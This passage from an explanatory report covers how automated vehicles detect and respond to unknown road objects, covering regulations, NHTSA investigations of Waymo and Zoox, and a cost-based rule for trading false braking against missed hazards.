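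UN Regulation No. 157, which applies to automated lane keeping on motorways, requires that the system not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Its track tests include stationary vehicles, a pedestrian and a target that represents a blocked lane. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, names debris and lost cargo among the things a system must detect and respond to. This requirement comes closest to a legal duty to handle unknown objects, but the regulation does not state what share of them a car must detect. Passing a test with a target the developer knows in advance is also limited evidence that a system can handle a ladder or a sofa.

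US federal regulators mostly act through investigations and recalls after something has gone wrong. According to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, NHTSA aims to finish competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. California's freeway ban is already a little like such a standard, since it lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective.

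### False braking against missed objects

A car that brakes for everything unfamiliar is also unsafe. In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked about cars that fail to respond to a traffic control device and cars that respond to one wrongly. The agency's clearest figures on needless braking are in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), where it concluded that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user (someone not protected by a car body), and three caused an injury. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025 and wrote that it may have braked unnecessarily hard because it was over-cautious or wrongly expected a collision.

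Waymo's 16 collisions with barriers injured nobody, but this doesn't show that missing objects is safer than false alarms. Many of the barriers were probably at entrances where cars move slowly, and with only 16 cases the true injury rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). These documents also don't give either company's mileage. The Zoox cases show that false alarms can injure people, including those behind the vehicle.

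The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let *q* be the probability that a flagged object is a real hazard, *M* the cost of hitting a real hazard and *B* the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is worth it when

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If hitting a hazard is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability *q* that an alarm is real exceeds 2%. If one alarm in ten is real, the car should therefore brake for every alarm, even though nine stops in ten would be needless. With enough alarms, the car would be unusable even though each stop was justified on its own.

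The number of alarms depends on driving time as well as precision. At ten frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a limit of one needless hard stop per 100 hours of driving allows one in 3.6 million frames. SynOE-OD drew about two false boxes per frame on Lost and Found. Tracking would remove some of them, but the benchmarks count errors per image or per pixel, so it is hard to say how far any method is from a usable rate.

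A gentler response lowers *B* and makes more of the uncertain alarms worth acting on, but it needs more distance. From 45 mph, a car needs about 100 m to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², compared with 29 m at 7 m/s². An uncertain detection at 100 m may be more useful than a confident one at 20 m. LIDO works well only up to 20 m. Waymo's construction-zone remedy takes the gentler approach by slowing the car when it detects that it may be in such a zone. The car still has to stop if the hazard turns out to be real, and on the flooded road in April 2026 Waymo's car slowed down but kept going.
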